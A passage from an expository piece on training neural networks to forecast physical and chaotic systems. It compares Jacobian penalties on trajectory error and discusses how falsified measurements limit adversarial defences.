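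Their experiments only partly support this argument. They trained networks on short stretches of simulated motion and tested them on trajectories five to eight times as long. Penalising the size of the whole Jacobian was the worst method on a rotating rigid body, which isn't chaotic. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic, it stabilised the forecasts, but other methods did better. A mild penalty doesn't necessarily force states together, and the choice of λ may matter more than whether the system is chaotic. Janvier and Meunier found λ hard to choose because short validation runs don't show errors that appear much later.

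The obvious reply is to penalise wrong sensitivity instead of all sensitivity. Janvier and Meunier's alternative compares the network's Jacobian J with the true one, J\*, along the direction F in which the system is moving:

‖(J\* − J)F‖²

This penalty is zero when the network responds correctly in that direction, however steep the response. When the true equations are unknown, the method estimates the true response from how the rate of change varies across three successive states. This version gave the best forecasts on the chaotic equation, better even than the version that used the exact equations. On the rigid body, a related penalty that matches the system's acceleration gave the lowest trajectory error of the methods compared, including a network trained on longer stretches.

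These experiments tested long forecasts, not attacks. Used as a defence, the penalty would check the network's response only in the direction of motion, but an attacker can push the state in any direction. Estimating the response from data also magnifies noise. If each measurement has an error with standard deviation 0.001 and the time step is 0.01, the estimated acceleration has an error of about 24. Tables of house prices have no sequence of states to compare, so ANSR has to take its threshold from the nearest neighbour.

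Local limits can let a network be steep where the data show it should be, but even a perfect derivative can't protect a forecast of a chaotic system from a falsified measurement. If an attacker changes the recorded starting state by 0.001 but not the real system, a perfect model amplifies the change, and its forecast is wrong by 0.15 after five units of time. Flattening the model would reduce this error but make its forecasts from unaltered measurements wrong.
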